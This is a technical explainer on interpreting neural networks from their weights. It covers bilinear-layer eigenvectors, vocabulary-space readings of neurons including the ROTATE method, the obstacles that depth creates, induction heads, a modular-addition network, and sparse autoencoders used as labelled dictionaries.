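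Pearce and colleagues used the pictures to compare other remedies. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels smoothed the edge patterns without removing them, and split some eigenvectors into copies that detect the same shape in different places. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, had little effect. Weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues. It is unclear whether noise does the same, because they report a decrease in the main text and an increase in an appendix.

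### Reading ordinary neurons as lists of words

Most language models don't have bilinear layers, so their neurons have no interaction matrices. But one can still study each neuron's input and output weights separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls them the neuron's key and value.

Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes. The same approach made the weights of a transformer with no layers readable, but here it ignores everything between the neuron and the output.

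Geva and colleagues tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they found the training text that activated it most and checked whether the next word was the top token on the neuron's list. In layers 1 to 10, this was almost never true. From layer 11 the rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random token. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token was "each", which was also the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most.

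So the lists for later layers contain real information, but the top token doesn't match at least 96% of the time. The authors suggest that earlier layers may use different directions from the output. Reading neurons one by one also reveals little about the layer as a whole. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top token differed from every individual neuron's top token.

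Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to keys and to attention weights. A neuron's response to x doesn't change if one converts x into token scores and back. One can apply the conversion back to the key instead of to x, which makes the key a list of tokens too. In practice they used an approximate conversion, because people read only the top tokens in such a list, and those from the exact conversion represent the key poorly. They also left out biases and layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before each layer.

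Another variant applies SVD to a whole MLP matrix and converts the singular vectors, rather than individual neurons, into tokens. Researchers tried this on GPT-2 models and often got lists of related words. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* continues this work, and its abstract presents SVD as an alternative to training auxiliary networks. But SVD can't separate features in superposition.

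### ROTATE

If a neuron has several meanings, its list of tokens mixes them together. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes ROTATE, a method for separating them. It finds directions close to the neuron's weights that each affect a small set of tokens.

They measure this with kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate a list of numbers:

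Kurt(z) = average of ((z − mean)/standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If one token in a hundred gets a score of 1 and the others get 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If half get 1 and half get −1, it is −2.

Neurons with one clear meaning tend to have high kurtosis, which is why it is useful to look for. Earlier researchers had identified a set of such neurons in two language models. Their median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in the other. In a third model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so high kurtosis isn't simply a property of the vocabulary.

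The method works on one weight vector w at a time:

1. Pick a random vector h and reflect w in the plane perpendicular to it, which gives a new vector v of the same length.
2. Convert v into token scores z with the unembedding matrix.
3. Adjust h, for up to 3,000 steps, to minimise −α log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w).
4. Save v as a "vocabulary channel".
5. Hide the tokens with the most extreme scores.
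6. Start again with a new h, until there are 50 channels.

In step 3, the first term favours directions that affect few tokens, the rest of the formula penalises directions that differ from w, and the constant α sets the balance between them. One reflection is enough because it can turn w into any other vector of the same length.

Step 5 is essential. Without hiding, the search kept finding nearly the same direction, and 20 searches accounted for an average of 19% of the original vector's length, compared with 78% with hiding. Hiding "glitch tokens" from the beginning also helps, because these tokens rarely appeared in training and their extreme embeddings pull the search toward them.

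The search finds the directions without using any text, but the channel labels depend partly on text. To label each channel, Avrahamy and colleagues gave a language model the channel's top 50 tokens and passages that strongly activated it.

### One neuron, two jobs

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google language model, shows why separate channels are useful. The model has gated layers, so the neuron has two sets of input weights. It applies a nonlinearity to the result of the first set (the gate), then multiplies that by the result of the second. The gate mostly determines whether the neuron activates, and the second set determines whether the activation is positive or negative.

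One channel of the gate responds to "until" and another to "negative". In the second set of weights, the "until" channel points away from the relevant inputs, while the "negative, positive" channel points towards them. The neuron's activation was −4.53 on a passage containing "it wasn't until 1817" and +2.76 on computer code with comparisons and minus signs.

A negative activation reverses the effect of a neuron's output weights, so the neuron promotes tokens it would otherwise suppress. For example, one neuron promotes words such as "positive" and "negative", along with dashes and closing brackets, when its activation is positive, but promotes "wasn't" and "didn't", words for "until" in several languages, and "wait" when its activation is negative. A single label for this neuron would have to cover both sets of tokens, which have little in common.

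### How well ROTATE works

Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma and two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta. In the first test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences. In the second test, a language model received a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the right description out of five. For comparison, they selected the features from existing sparse autoencoders that were closest to each neuron's weights.

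| | pass rate: ROTATE | pass rate: best autoencoder version | right description: ROTATE | right description: best autoencoder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE did better in every layer, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the first test. In the second test, a judge that guesses is right 20% of the time. If the judge guessed whenever the channels didn't explain a text, its score of 49% to 60% means that the channels explained about 36% to 50% of the texts. These texts were among the 1,000 that activated each neuron most, and weaker activations may be harder to explain.

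The comparison with autoencoders somewhat favors ROTATE. The autoencoders' developers trained them to represent activations in the residual stream, not to decompose neurons, and the comparison used only 15 autoencoder features per neuron but 50 ROTATE channels. The result is fair evidence that ROTATE is better at decomposing neurons, but weak evidence that it finds better features in general.

Ablation provides stronger evidence. When the researchers removed from a neuron's input weights the channel that best matched a text, the neuron's activation on that text fell to around zero. Removing a different channel barely changed it. Some drop was inevitable because they had matched each text to the channel that aligned with it best, but the other channels could have contributed more than they did. On the output side, removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens by 87% to 90% when the model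 decoded the neuron's weights into words. Removing a different channel raised their frequency by 14% to 24% on average, with a lot of variation.

The channels do more than rearrange the neuron's original list of tokens, since 97.1% of their top tokens are outside the top 200 on that list. But the median position of these tokens is 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle, so the search may be finding words the neuron has little to do with. Although the researchers got similar channels from different random starts, that doesn't rule this out, because a search could find the same irrelevant words every time. The tests on real activations are better evidence, and they suggest that the neuron has little to do with the words in some channels, but that many other channels are relevant to it.

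The channels also helped to describe whole neurons. A language model combined the labels of 50 channels into a description, and a second model compared it with descriptions based on the texts that activate the neuron most. For moderately strong activations, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with those from the most elaborate method based on such texts. For the strongest activations, ROTATE was nearly tied with a simpler method that combined top texts with the original token lists. This is expected, since a description written from the strongest activations should do best on those.

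Running ROTATE on one set of weights for every neuron in a layer took 3.8 hours for Gemma and 6.7 hours for Llama on a single high-end GPU. ROTATE's main limitation is that it can only find meanings that correspond to tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues say that neurons that adjust the model's confidence or track position in the text are outside its scope.

### Signs of a bad reading

With any of these methods, it is possible to do the mathematics correctly and still end up with a bad explanation.

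The easiest sign to check for is a flat spectrum, in which many eigenvalues have similar sizes. No short list of directions then summarises the layer, and the individual directions may be arbitrary, as they were for the triangle of features with its two equal singular values. Small changes in the weights can also rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. Retraining the network and comparing the eigenvectors, as Pearce and colleagues did, is a good way to detect this.

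Even when the spectrum is steep, a small singular value doesn't prove that a direction is noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that in transformers the smallest singular values also differ from what chance would produce. For the digit classifier, the researchers could safely ignore everything below the first few values because they measured the accuracy afterwards.

A subtler problem is that eigenvectors are perpendicular, while real features needn't be. Suppose a layer adds up the squared strengths of two overlapping features, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The first eigenvector points along a + b and the second along a − b, so neither is a feature, even though their eigenvalues, 1.6 and 0.4, are clearly separated. Pearce and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest learning a sparse dictionary from the weights as a possible solution.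 Even on MNIST, one eigenvector for the digit 1 represented 1s with one slope in its positive region and 1s with another slope in its negative region.

Pictures can also mislead people who don't test them, and so can lists of words. In the workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues, the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to three images of 4s. They expected a negative eigenvector, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this out. When Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's original token list into groups of 50 tokens and had a language model describe each group, only 10% of the descriptions passed their first test, fewer than would pass by chance.

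The best way to check an explanation is to change something and see whether the network responds as predicted. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors for a digit to construct faint patterns that, when added to images of other digits, should make the network classify them as that digit. They designed each pattern to activate one eigenvector without activating the other main ones. The patterns reduced accuracy much more than scrambled versions did, and the network misclassified more images as the intended digit. In the network trained without regularisation, this worked even when they changed only pixels at the edge of the image, where the eigenvectors had shown signs of overfitting.

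## Why reading the weights stopped at one layer

In *Deep Interpretable Models*, the project page for a 2025 paper, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues write that earlier weight-based work covered only single layers, and that researchers needed sparse dictionary learning to divide deeper models into smaller problems. This method learns a large set of directions from a layer's activations, so that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them.

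The claim that reading the weights stopped at one layer is partly about history, where it has exceptions, and partly about what depth does to a network. The technical part holds up better, because adding a second layer causes at least five different problems, and fixing one usually leaves the others in place.

### A middle layer has no labels

The inputs and outputs of a layer in the middle of a network are not pixels, tokens or classes, so its weights have no labels. Pearce and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, because in deeper models the method relies on features that sparse autoencoders learned from a dataset.

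One might hope to find the labels by staring at the weights for long enough, but the weights around a middle layer depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose one bilinear layer outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the next layer computes their product. We can replace them with

p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

and adjust the weights on both sides to compensate. The network gives the same output as before on every input, but the second layer now computes ½p² − ½q². In the first version it looks like an AND gate for two features, and in the second like a comparison between two squared quantities. If h₁ stands for negation and h₂ for negative sentiment, the first version is the better explanation, but we can't learn that from these weights. Eigendecomposition produces the second version every time.

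Nobody has this freedom at the pixels, because the dataset fixes what each input number means.

### The effect of a weight depends on the input

Here are two neurons that add up the same two inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Two neurons both have weights of 1 and 1, but on binary inputs the first is an AND gate and the second counts how many inputs are on. A reader can tell them apart by checking their biases.

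The biases don't help with the next layer. Suppose it has a weight of 3 on the AND neuron. Multiplying the weights along the path gives 3 × 1 = 3 as the effect of x₁. This is correct when x₂ is on, but when x₂ is off, x₁ has no effect. So with the same weights, whether 3 is a good summary depends on which inputs occur. If at least one of the two is always on, the neuron equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and we can treat it as linear. If they are never on together, the neuron is always off and we can delete it.

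Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, describe how much complexity nonlinearities add. If ten linear layers each have a 100-by-100 matrix, we can multiply them into a single matrix with 10,000 entries. With a ReLU after each layer, we have to keep all 100,000 entries, and they add that the complexity grows exponentially with depth.

A ReLU also prevents us from changing the axes to something more convenient, as we did with p and q, because it acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have pre-activations of 1 and −1, applying ReLU and then adding gives 1, while adding first gives 0. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues describe this restriction as one of two main reasons researchers had treated MLP layers as irreducible. The other is that the nonlinearity typically creates interactions of every order between the inputs, not only between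 pairs.

### Multiplying the layers out makes them enormous

Bilinear layers have no element-wise nonlinearity, so we can multiply out a stack of them into one polynomial. The first layer outputs products of two inputs. The second multiplies pairs of those outputs, which gives products of four inputs, and L layers give products of 2^L inputs.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) studies an image classifier with three bilinear layers, each taking 256 numbers as input. Writing out the full function for one output requires a table with an entry for every ordered choice of eight of these numbers, repeats allowed, which is 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, entries that differ only in order can be merged, but about 5 × 10¹⁴ remain. The three layers have only about 400,000 weights, and the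 table contains no information that these weights lack. The difficulty is finding a shorter description of the same function.

One approach is to work backwards from the output, as Pearce and colleagues did for a two-layer digit classifier in the workshop paper. They took each digit's eigenvectors in the second layer, treated each one as an output of the first layer, and decomposed again. This also solves the labelling problem, because the labels come from the digits at one end and the pixels at the other. Each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the first-layer pictures that most increased the positive eigenvector's input had sharp lines specific to a 6. The pictures that pushed the negative eigenvector's input below zero had vague shapes resembling a 6. Pearce and colleagues hypothesise that a badly drawn 0 or 8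 would match the vague shapes but not the sharp lines, and so get a lower score.

The number of pictures grows quickly with depth. With a width of 300, each digit has up to 300 eigenvectors in the second layer, and each of those has up to 300 in the first, for up to 90,000 pictures per digit. A third layer would raise that to 27 million. Most would have small eigenvalues, and one could prune them, but Pearce and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to large models without improvements.

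### A direction can matter to a layer but not to the network

Pruning requires knowing which directions are important, and a single layer's weights can be misleading about this. Suppose two linear layers each multiply two directions by fixed amounts:

| | direction 1 | direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first layer | 10 | 1 |
| second layer | 0.001 | 5 |
| both together | 0.01 | 5 |

SVD of the first layer ranks direction 1 ten times higher than direction 2, but direction 2 is 500 times stronger in the network as a whole. Keeping only the first layer's top direction would therefore discard nearly everything the network does.

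Checking the second layer would catch the mistake in this example, but not in every network. If the first layer's strengths are 10, 5 and 0.1, and the second layer's are 0.1, 5 and 10, the combined strengths are their products, 1, 25 and 1. The middle direction is by far the strongest in the whole network, even though it isn't the strongest in either layer.

Linear layers can be handled by multiplying their matrices before applying SVD. This is impossible with ReLUs, and with bilinear layers the product is the enormous table described above. The problem also arises outside toy examples. In their three-layer classifier, Dooms and colleagues found no low-rank structure when they decomposed each layer separately, but a lot when they decomposed the layers together.

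### Superposition adds connections that aren't there

As the triangle of features showed, overlap puts misleading entries in a table of connections, even when every feature has the right name. In larger networks, each misleading entry is smaller, but there are many more. Suppose 10,000 features point in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a later layer reads each one along the direction in which an earlier layer wrote it. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so each row of the table has one real connection of 1 and 9,999 misleading entries of about 0.03. The squares of the misleading entries add up to about 10, so the real connection contributes only about a tenth of the row's sum of squares.

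The network can tolerate this because few features are active at once. If 20 are active, the interference on any reading is typically about 0.14, small compared with 1. But someone reading the weights sees the connections to all 10,000 features, including those that almost never matter. Deleting every small entry could remove real connections, since some of those may be small too.

Language models probably have a lot of this. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and they pass information through the stream to just as many neurons in later layers.

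### Normalisation and attention

Layer normalisation is one of two further complications in transformers. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this operation is linear, so one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, except for the division by the stream's standard deviation, which varies with the input. If the rest of the stream becomes ten times larger, a given contribution to it has a tenth of its former effect on the next layer. The division scales everything that passes through one normalisation step equally, so those contributions can still be compared with each other, but it makes contributions that pass through different layers hard to compare. Batch normalisation doesn't have this problem because it uses fixed averages after training.

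The other reason is that attention heads use softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If a third token with a score of 4 appears, the first token's share falls to 12%, although its score hasn't changed. We can therefore calculate the score for a pair of tokens from the weights, but the share depends on the rest of the text.

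### Reading two attention layers together

However, Elhage and colleagues read two layers at once in small transformers that had attention layers but no MLP layers. They did this by treating the attention pattern (the share of attention that each position gives to every other position) as already known. Everything else in an attention layer is matrix multiplication, so the scores for the next token become a linear function of the input tokens.

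In a model with one attention layer, the final scores are a product with one factor per stage, and expanding the product turns it into a sum:

scores = W_U W_E + A¹(W_U W¹ W_E) + A²(W_U W² W_E) + …

The first term is the table from the transformer with no layers. For each head h, A^h is its attention pattern, which moves information between positions, and W^h is the matrix that determines what the head copies. Each term corresponds to one path from the input tokens to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this decomposition path expansion.

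It leaves two tables to read for each head, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

- **the QK circuit** gives the attention score between each current token and each earlier token, before the softmax
- **the OV circuit** shows how attending to a given token changes the score of each possible next token

The rows and columns of both tables are tokens, so every entry already has a label. Researchers can use these entries to predict odd mistakes. For example, if one head makes "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after "keep", it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely, because one table pairs the earlier token with the current token and the other pairs it with the next token. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights. But with about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries, and the researchers compare understanding such a model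 to understanding a giant linear regression.

A second attention layer adds paths that pass through one head in each layer. If each layer has 12 heads, the sum has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. To check whether the pairs mattered, the researchers ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns fixed and removed the contribution of all the pairs. This changed the model's loss only slightly, so they concentrated on the other paths.

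Depth mattered much more for the attention scores. A head in the second layer computes its scores from a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output, so its QK circuit expands into several terms too. One of these terms explains what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" has just appeared for a second time:

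1. At every position, a first-layer head copies the previous token into the stream. So the stream at the first "ley" includes a record that "Durs" came before it.
2. At the second "Durs", a second-layer head gives high attention scores to positions where the recorded previous token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "ley".
3. The second-layer head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

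If this explanation is right, the QK term that passes through the previous-token head should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should increase the score of whichever token the head attends to. Both should produce mostly positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures. This doesn't prove the explanation, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores. The researchers also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads attended where the explanation predicted, even though such text looks nothing like ordinary writing.

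This reading did cover two layers, and it held up outside the training distribution, but the researchers also used data to find it. They looked at attention patterns on text and used measured losses to decide which paths to ignore. They later corrected one figure because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

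### Why MLP layers blocked this approach

MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues couldn't expand the product through these layers because the layers use GELU, a smooth nonlinear function similar to ReLU.

In a model with a single MLP layer, one can still read each neuron's weights as lists of tokens, but most neurons had no clear meaning. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. With more MLP layers, one also has to work out how the neurons in one layer affect those in the next.

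If we treat the neurons' on-off pattern as known, as with the attention pattern, a network with ReLU neurons becomes linear on a given input. But the on-off pattern covers thousands of unlabeled neurons and changes with the input, so it is harder to understand than an attention pattern, which just lists which words attend to which.

Even without MLP layers, the growing number of paths would eventually cause trouble. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 169 paths and a twelve-layer model has 13¹², or about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues expected their methods to explain only a small portion of a large language model.

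### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe a rare case in which researchers understood an MLP layer in detail. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock. The model had only one transformer layer, but that layer contained four attention heads and an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons, so many of its weights connected internal values with no obvious meaning.

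The names came from mathematics. Any list of 113 values can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves with 56 different frequencies, and this way of describing it is called a Fourier basis. When Nanda and colleagues rewrote the embedding matrix in this basis, only six frequencies had a significant size, and the later parts of the network used five of them. This suggested the following algorithm, where w = 2πk/113 for each of the five frequencies k:

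1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places it on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). They use identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The network needs several frequencies because one wave is too smooth. At the lowest possible frequency, an answer off by one scores 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's 1. If the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer one higher would score about −2.

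The weights alone provide good evidence for step 3. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix and compared the result with a matrix built from just ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The two differed by less than 0.55% of the original matrix's size. For step 2 they relied on activations. They ran the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along those ten directions. Ablations supported the whole account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output significantly increased the loss, and removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

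This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, but Yip and colleagues object that it leaves the MLP as a black box. It describes what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. They filled this gap for a related group of networks, which average the two points on the circle before the MLP. In those networks, each neuron mainly responds to one frequency and has its own phase φ, which is the position where its wave starts. Its output weights follow a wave with a phase of 2φ. The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the sum over all the neurons is close to an integral with a known value:

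∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve. Using this description, Yip and colleagues could bound the MLP's error from its weights without running it on every pair of inputs. Their standard was modest, since the bound only had to be smaller than the quantity the MLP computes. Still, the result shows that a ReLU layer can be read from its weights when we know what its input and output features represent and hundreds of its neurons follow one formula.

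Most networks don't meet these conditions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies related tasks, describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition. Even on this task, the details vary between networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that one-layer MLPs used as many frequencies as possible (56 for a modulus of 113), that one-layer transformers used far fewer, and that different training settings led to different circuits. Researchers are still working out exactly how a two-layer network uses its Fourier features to add, which is the subject of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

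### How much of the claim is true

Some weight-based work did get beyond a single layer. Elhage and colleagues read two attention layers together, and Cammarata and colleagues had already traced curve detectors through several layers of an image classifier. Dooms himself co-wrote the workshop paper on the two-layer digit classifier.

The evidence suggests that before 2025, nobody had a general method for reading several nonlinear layers together from their weights. Each success with multiple layers relied on something most networks lack, such as having tokens as both inputs and outputs with no MLP layers between them, neurons that happened to have clear meanings, or a task whose mathematics was already known. Most of these networks were also tiny.

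The claim that deeper models needed sparse dictionary learning is harder to defend. None of these successes used it, although they don't show that anyone could have read a large language model without it. Dictionaries name the features in middle layers and can separate features in superposition, so they address two of the five problems directly. Splitting a network into single layers also avoids the growth in the number of terms, because nobody has to multiply the layers together. But naming the features on both sides of a ReLU doesn't make the ReLU linear, and a feature that looks important in one layer may have little effect on the network's output.

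## Using sparse autoencoders to split a deep network into single-layer problems

To label the inputs and outputs of a middle layer, researchers can learn one dictionary of features from the activations before the layer and another from those after it, and then read the layer's weights as connections between the two. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two points in the network with a single layer between them.
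2. Train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations at each point, and name the features it learns.
3. Rewrite the weights between the two points in terms of those features.
4. Read the largest entries and check the explanation on real inputs.

Step 3 still uses the network's own weights, and only the labels come from data. But a different pair of dictionaries gives different labels, and so turns the same weights into a different table.

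### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE learns to reproduce an activation x by way of a long list of numbers z, most of which are zero:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + d

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row for each feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one direction f for each active feature to produce the reconstruction x̂. The biases are c and d. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over many activations, of

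‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, and λ sets how much it counts.

The triangle of features shows why the sparsity term is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, the activation (0.5, 0.87) is features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, but it is also features 1 and 2, each at strength 2, plus feature 3 at strength 1. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity term is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first.

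The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If a single feature is present at strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. Shrinking every z and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate would avoid most of the penalty, so researchers fix the length of the decoder directions at 1.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe variants that researchers developed to avoid the problem. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features instead of their strengths.

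To name a feature, people look at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so.

### Rewriting the weights of a bilinear layer

A bilinear layer is a good place to use these labels, because its weights are already a table of pairs. Let b_ijk be the weight on the product of input coordinates j and k in output coordinate i. Pearce and colleagues convert this table into one between features:

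B_abc = Σ_ijk e_ai b_ijk f_bj f_ck

- a is a feature in the output dictionary, and b and c are a pair of features in the input dictionary
- i is a coordinate of the layer's output, and j and k are coordinates of its input
- e_ai is entry i of the encoder direction for output feature a
- f_bj is entry j of the decoder direction for input feature b, and f_ck is entry k of the one for c

The sum runs over every combination of i, j and k. To see where the formula comes from, replace the layer's input with its reconstruction, a sum of decoder directions. The layer multiplies this sum by itself, so each pair of features contributes the product of their strengths times a fixed amount. The output SAE's encoder then measures how much of each output feature the result contains. Leaving out biases, this gives

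z_a = ReLU(Σ_bc B_abc z_b z_c)

In a TopK SAE, feature a must also be among the k largest to count as active.

The new table is bigger than the old one but easier to use. In the smallest language model that Pearce and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 512 dimensions, the dictionaries have four times as many features, and k is 30. Each output feature therefore has about 2.1 million entries, counting each pair once, but only 30 input features are active on any one input, so only 465 entries can matter. Finding those entries again requires data, to show which pairs of features are active together.

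### A circuit for "not"

The model has six layers and about 33 million parameters, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Pearce and colleagues looked at two output features in layer 4 that are both active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. The SAE presumably needs two features to represent opposite directions along the same line because a feature's strength can't be negative.

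They call the first feature "not-good", apparently after the phrase it helps to produce. If a story is going badly, the model may predict a word like "bad". After "not", it has to predict "good" instead to keep the same meaning.

The largest entries in this feature's table form an AND gate. Input features that promote negative words have strong positive entries with negation features, but both kinds have almost no effect when paired with themselves. One input feature that promotes positive words has entries of the opposite sign. All of these entries are much larger than usual for pairs of different features, whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.004.

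Two eigenvalues stand out in the feature's interaction matrix, 0.62 and −0.66, which are the AND-gate pair mentioned earlier. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions nearly cancel, but together with a negation feature it strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

The real features follow this pattern only approximately. Pearce and colleagues calculated the strength of not-good from the two eigenvectors and compared it with the true strength on inputs where the feature was active. The correlation was 0.66, which means the two eigenvectors account for about 44% of the variation. For large activations, the correlation was 0.76. They also say that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it is poor evidence of how often the method works.

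### Most features need few directions

A wider test, on this model and two larger ones, gave better evidence. One of the larger models has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, the other has 16 layers and 335 million, and both were trained on web text. For a layer about two thirds of the way through each model, the researchers approximated every output feature by its strongest eigenvectors. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was around 0.65. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Most features with low correlations were only weakly active.

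This is encouraging, because a layer with hundreds of input dimensions could have needed hundreds of eigenvectors for each feature. But the test used only the output dictionary, so someone still has to interpret the eigenvectors, for instance by comparing them with features in the input dictionary, as Pearce and colleagues did for the negation circuit.

The correlations also cover only inputs on which the feature was active. Correlations on other inputs were generally lower, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise. Predicting what the network will do also requires knowing when a feature will stay off, and the reported correlations don't measure how well two eigenvectors predict that.

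### Choosing where and how to train

For a weight-based analysis, the two SAEs have to sit immediately before and after the layer. Pearce and colleagues put the first on the residual stream and the second on the MLP layer's output. The residual stream after the layer would be a worse place for the second SAE because it also contains everything earlier layers added.

The next choice is the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Four of them show the trend:

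| features in dictionary | average number active | mean squared error | loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Setting the layer's activations to zero greatly increases the model's prediction loss. "Loss recovered" is the share of that increase avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead of zeros. Larger dictionaries are more accurate, but the last doubling in size reduced the squared error by only 6%.

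Sparsity involves a similar trade-off. Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction, but the number of pairs that can matter on one input grows with the square of the number of active features. Going from 30 active features to 60 raises it from 465 to 1,830. Pearce and colleagues chose 30 as a good balance.

They also found that longer training improved the two-eigenvector approximation far more than it improved the usual SAE metrics. They trained five SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in their largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. Between the shortest run and the longest, the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, and the loss recovered rose from 60% to 66%, but the average correlation with the approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Someone who stopped early because the error had levelled off would have had a dictionary that was nearly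 useless for reading the weights.

### What the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary contains only features that were active in its training text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into this problem when trying to detect harmful requests to a chat model. Their existing SAEs had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no model responses. Fine-tuning them on real chats worked about as well as training new ones from scratch, but closed only about half of the performance gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples.

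If an input feature is missing, the table has no entry to explain part of the layer's output. The usual remedy is to train the autoencoder on text similar to the text being studied. That doesn't help with the secret phrases that make weight-based analysis attractive, because nobody knows to include them in the training text.

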